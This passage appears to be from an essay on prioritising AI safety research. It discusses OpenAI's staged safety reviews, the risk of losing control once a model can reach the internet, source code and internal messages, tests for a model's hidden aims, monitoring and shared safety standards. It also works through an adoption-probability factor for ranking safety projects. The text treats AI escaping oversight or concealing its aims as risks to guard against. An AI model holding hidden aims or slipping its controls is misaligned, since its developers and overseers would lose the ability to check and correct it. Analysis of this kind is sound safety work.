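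OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, extends the idea to a model's whole life. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from isolated research to staff use, and again before public release. The reviewers assess the safeguards as well as the model. If the evidence isn't good enough, the company may stop training or cancel the release. The step to staff use matters most for the risk of losing control, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages.

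Under this kind of rule, a developer may be unable to release its model until it has a good test for hidden aims, so early research on such tests saves time. Without the rule, the test is extra work that the developer could skip.

The weakness is that OpenAI oversees its own decisions, through an internal group that advises on them and a board committee that supervises. Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive.

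At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared industry standards. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time AI passed an agreed level of capability, starting with whether people can monitor the model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company has defined neither the level nor the evidence a developer would need. A shared rule would still help with the main problem in the race model, which is that a company that adopts strict standards alone may lose to a less careful one. If every team in the model has to reach a safety level of at least 0.9, the chance of disaster can't exceed 10%.

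### What adoption means for ranking

The formula for comparing projects assumes that people will use a working solution. We can correct for this by multiplying a project's value by *a*, the chance that the developer of the decisive system adopts the solution.

For example, one method might remove eight points of risk but slow training by a third, so that a is only 10%. Another might remove three points and barely slow training, so that a is 60%. In expectation, the stronger method removes 0.8 points and the weaker one 1.8. A third team might do more good by making the stronger method slow training less. If that raised a from 10% to 40%, it would remove another 2.4 points in expectation, more than the weaker method does. By this reasoning, halving the cost of OpenAI's monitoring could do as much good as inventing a new way to monitor.

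Making solutions easier to check also raises a. A law or an agreement between rivals can require only what somebody can verify. An inspector can confirm that a training cluster has no internet connection, but would struggle to confirm that a company has thought carefully about its model's aims. OpenAI's *AI policy window* supports mandatory national safety requirements and a California bill on standards for AI auditors. Auditors will need tests that give the same result whoever runs them, and researchers can develop those now.

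A method also does more good if every developer can use it. Suppose five companies are equally likely to build the decisive system. If only one of them has the method, there is at most a 20% chance that the decisive system will use it. If all five have it and each has a 60% chance of using it, the chance rises to 60%. Researchers can help by avoiding methods that depend on one company's secret designs, and by separating safety techniques from discoveries that would make a rival's models more capable. Companies are reluctant to share such discoveries.

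The value of a should guide the choice only up to a point. As with the product reliability project, the methods that companies adopt most readily are often the ones they would have developed anyway, so a high a comes with a high c and the two can cancel out. Outside funders can probably add most where a method is cheap enough for a company to accept but not profitable enough for it to invent.
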